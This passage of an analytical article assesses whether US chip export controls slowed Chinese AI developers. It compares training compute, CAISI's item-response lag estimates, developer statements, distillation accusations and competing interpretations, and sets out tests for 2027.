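| Grok 3 | United States | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
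| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

The largest American training run in the table used about 33 times as many operations as the largest Chinese one. Most of the Chinese models scored far higher than GPT-4 had in 2023, with about a fifth as many operations. Compute also predicted rank poorly among American models, since GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the operations.

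China had enough chips for much larger runs. A run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations takes about 4,900 H100s working for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, and a run of 10^26 takes about 32,000. China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents could in theory carry out more than fifty runs of 10^26 at once, but many companies share the chips, and much of the stock is serving users or consists of H20s, which are poor at training.

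The American advantage in the size of single training runs may also have shrunk, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If other American developers do the same, comparing final training runs will not show the main effect of a chip shortage, which is to leave less compute for experiments and for serving customers.

### How testers measure a lag in months

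The lag is usually the time since American models first had the abilities that the best Chinese model has now. Testers first need a common scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school exams, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

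If the ability equals the difficulty, the model has an even chance. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and CAISI rescales them so that 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The difference of 460 points means

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14 times the odds.

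On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

To estimate when China will match today's best American model, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) extended the trend of Chinese ECI scores in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The analyst expected them to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This forecast depends on the trend continuing, whereas most published lags describe past gaps.

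News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which estimated 6% for June, down from 9% in May. These percentages are hard to interpret because a few points can mean very different things on different tests. In CAISI's results, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of maths problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test of moving software between programming languages. An average that includes many easy tests makes the two models look nearly equal.

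### From DeepSeek V3 to Qwen4-Max

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. The table compares results from CAISI and scaling01 with those in yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that uses the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to short programming tasks and agentic tasks. The lag for DeepSeek R1 is based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates for OpenAI's first reasoning models.

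| Chinese model | Released | American models at a similar level | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Between o1-mini and o1 | 1–4 | Epoch AI's scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | About 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 | CAISI |
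| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01, using ECI |

V4's lag is two months on one measure and eight on CAISI's. DeepSeek's own report also implied about two months. CAISI's figure is probably the better estimate for general ability, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included private ones that developers could not practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a larger lag on private tests, where models with downloadable weights trailed by 8 to 10 months, compared with 4 to 6 on public ones.

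Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, caused the most alarm in Washington. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages but was much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

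DeepSeek V4 uses Huawei's Ascend chips, but it remains unclear how much of its training, if any, took place on them. Running a finished model on Ascend chips is much easier than training one on them. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia H200s and B200s, so its results don't show how well the model works on Huawei's chips. If V4 was trained mostly on Ascend chips, it would be strong evidence that China can now stay within a year of the frontier on its own hardware.

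Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed, according to Bloomberg, that it rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CAISI's tests contradicted DeepSeek's similar claim for V4, so Alibaba's claim needs an outside check too.

The best estimate of the lag is therefore four to eight months as of mid-2026. Epoch AI's average since 2023 is seven months, with a range from four to fourteen, so there is no clear sign that the lag grew as the American lead in compute did. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant, because the best models now improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason before answering. A seven-month lag comes to 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

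Public releases may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by late February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 suspects that American companies hold back their strongest models over worries about hacking and weapons.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained of compute shortages for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to lower training compute.

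eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese technology leaders lowered expectations that they would soon overtake the United States. At a Beijing conference that month, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, said OpenAI put huge amounts of compute into research on its next models, while Alibaba needed most of its own just to serve customers.

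The complaints became more specific in November 2026. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need twelve months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027.

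These statements are not neutral evidence, because a company can use a shortage to excuse a late product. But Chinese companies also have a reason to keep quiet about shortages, since the government presents their success as the result of self-reliance. Alibaba's forecast is the most credible, because investors punish a company that predicts slower growth.

The licence rule for remote access cannot have caused all the November delays, because existing services still had months to apply. Tencent's model must have been running late before the rule, perhaps because Beijing was holding back H200s. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Egypt Independent, said Chinese AI companies could not rely on domestic chips instead because they "can't get the volume".

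### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

Judging the controls means comparing Chinese models with those that China would have built without them. Several things make that comparison difficult.

Some of the best-known Chinese models used chips from before the controls were tightened. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s by 2022, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. V3 and R1 therefore show what a good team could do under the weak first version of the limit, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the later one.

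Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, and rented chips added more. A Chinese model may do well because compute matters less than expected or because its developer had more compute than the controls allowed, and outsiders rarely know which chips the developer used to train it.

Chinese developers may also have learned from American models. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other companies of buying bulk subscriptions to American models and training on their answers, a method known as distillation. The agencies said the copied capabilities were worth billions of dollars and that the method had let DeepSeek understate V3's training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial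 Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted technique in the industry.

The cost figure multiplies V3's 2.8 million chip-hours by $2 and leaves out earlier research and experiments. If distillation helped much, part of the compute behind Chinese models was American. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says K3's uneven results fit this explanation, but they could also mean that the company concentrated on programming.

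A lack of money would have limited some companies even without the controls. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Chan attributes the shortage at Chinese start-ups to both export controls and limited capital. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Even at $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s would have cost about $140 million. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could have paid for such a run several times over, so the controls probably held them back more.

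Some of China's lag behind the United States would probably exist without the controls. The French company Mistral also trailed US developers, although it could buy any chip it could pay for. Its Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had reached in January. The comparison is imperfect, however, because China has more AI researchers and larger technology companies than France and might have made much better use of the same access.

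### Four readings of the record

**The controls worked but leaked.** On this view, compute matters as much as supporters of the controls thought, and Chinese developers stayed close because they obtained so much of it. The scale of smuggling and renting supports this, as do resale prices for smuggled Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI puts at up to about twice the original price. Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay that much if better software could replace the chips. The weakness of this reading is that it can explain almost any result, since a small lag can be attributed to leaks and a large one to the controls.

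**Efficiency made up for compute.** Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that losing Nvidia's chips forced Chinese researchers to innovate. A good example is their work on attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the earlier ones. In a text of 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention makes about 5 billion comparisons. If the model first picks the 2,000 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one, it makes about 200 million, plus the picking itself, which takes less computation. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov credits Chinese labs with cutting this work about tenfold.

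The Chinese models in Epoch AI's data perform impressively for the amount of compute they used. R1 scored as high as Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the operations, although R1 reasons before answering and the tested version of Grok 3 did not. But Chinese labs publish many of their methods, which American companies can use with more chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that scaling laws and reasoning models came from companies with a lot of compute. Efficiency can explain how China kept up, but it gives little reason to expect China to get ahead.

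**The controls bite on experiments and customers.** Training a model once is often the smaller part of the bill. Producing one token with DeepSeek's V3 takes about 2 operations for each of its 37 billion active parameters, or 7.4 × 10^10. Training V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 operations, so the compute for serving equals the compute for training after

3.4 × 10^24 ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 46 trillion tokens.

A service handling a trillion tokens a day would reach that point in less than seven weeks. Experiments use still more compute, and a developer who runs fewer of them learns more slowly. Lin's remark and Alibaba's forecast support this reading. The low prices of Chinese models count somewhat against it, because a company short of chips should charge more. CAISI found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Efficient design or subsidies could explain the low prices.

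**The effect of the controls is delayed.** Chips bought in one year train models in the next and stay useful for several more. Nvidia sold H800s until late 2023, Chinese companies built clusters with them in 2024, and the H20 and smuggled chips followed. The controls might therefore start to hurt only when American developers train on several newer generations of chips that China lacks. The delays announced in November 2026 fit this view. But supporters of the controls have been able to say "not yet" since 2023, and their prediction will eventually stop being useful unless they say when the effect should appear.

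These readings are compatible. The record up to mid-2026 best fits a mixture of leaks in the controls and efficiency among Chinese developers. The controls most clearly hurt those developers' ability to run experiments and serve customers.

### What 2027 could show

If BIS enforces it, the remote-access rule would be a better test than anything before it, because Chinese developers would lose much of their rented compute in a short time and the competing interpretations of the record imply different results.

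| Reading | What should happen if renting falls sharply | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The controls leaked | The lag grows within about a year, most of all for companies that rented heavily | The same companies keep pace without rented chips |
| Efficiency replaced compute | The lag stays the same or shrinks | Efficient labs fall behind despite publishing new methods |
| Experiments and customers suffer | The best models stay close, but releases become rarer and cloud services ration use or raise prices | Releases and cloud growth return to normal without new chips |
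| The effect is delayed | The lag grows even for companies that never rented, as their old chips age | The lag is still about seven months in 2028 |

Even this test is flawed, because American AI companies are restricting Chinese access to their models at the same time as the government restricts access to chips, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of the chip controls and opponents of distillation will both claim credit. The headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that the lag could reach nine months, but that figure combines the effects of both restrictions. Nine months is also only one month more than the lag CAISI had measured for V4, so it would be weak evidence of any change.

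Comparing companies would help separate the causes. A developer that rented many chips but did little distillation should be hurt mainly by the chip rule, while one that owned its chips and relied on distilling American models should be hurt mainly by the other restrictions. The comparison would require Chinese companies to disclose where they train and on what data, which few have reason to do.

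### Verdict

Chinese models lagged behind American ones, as the case for the controls predicted, but only by months, and the gap did not clearly grow through mid-2026. Nobody can say how much of the lag the controls caused. Because enforcement was weak, China also never faced the shortage that the rules would have caused as written.

Critics were right that Chinese developers would find ways to use limited compute more efficiently. The stronger claim that the controls therefore made no difference is hard to reconcile with what those developers say and the prices they pay for chips.
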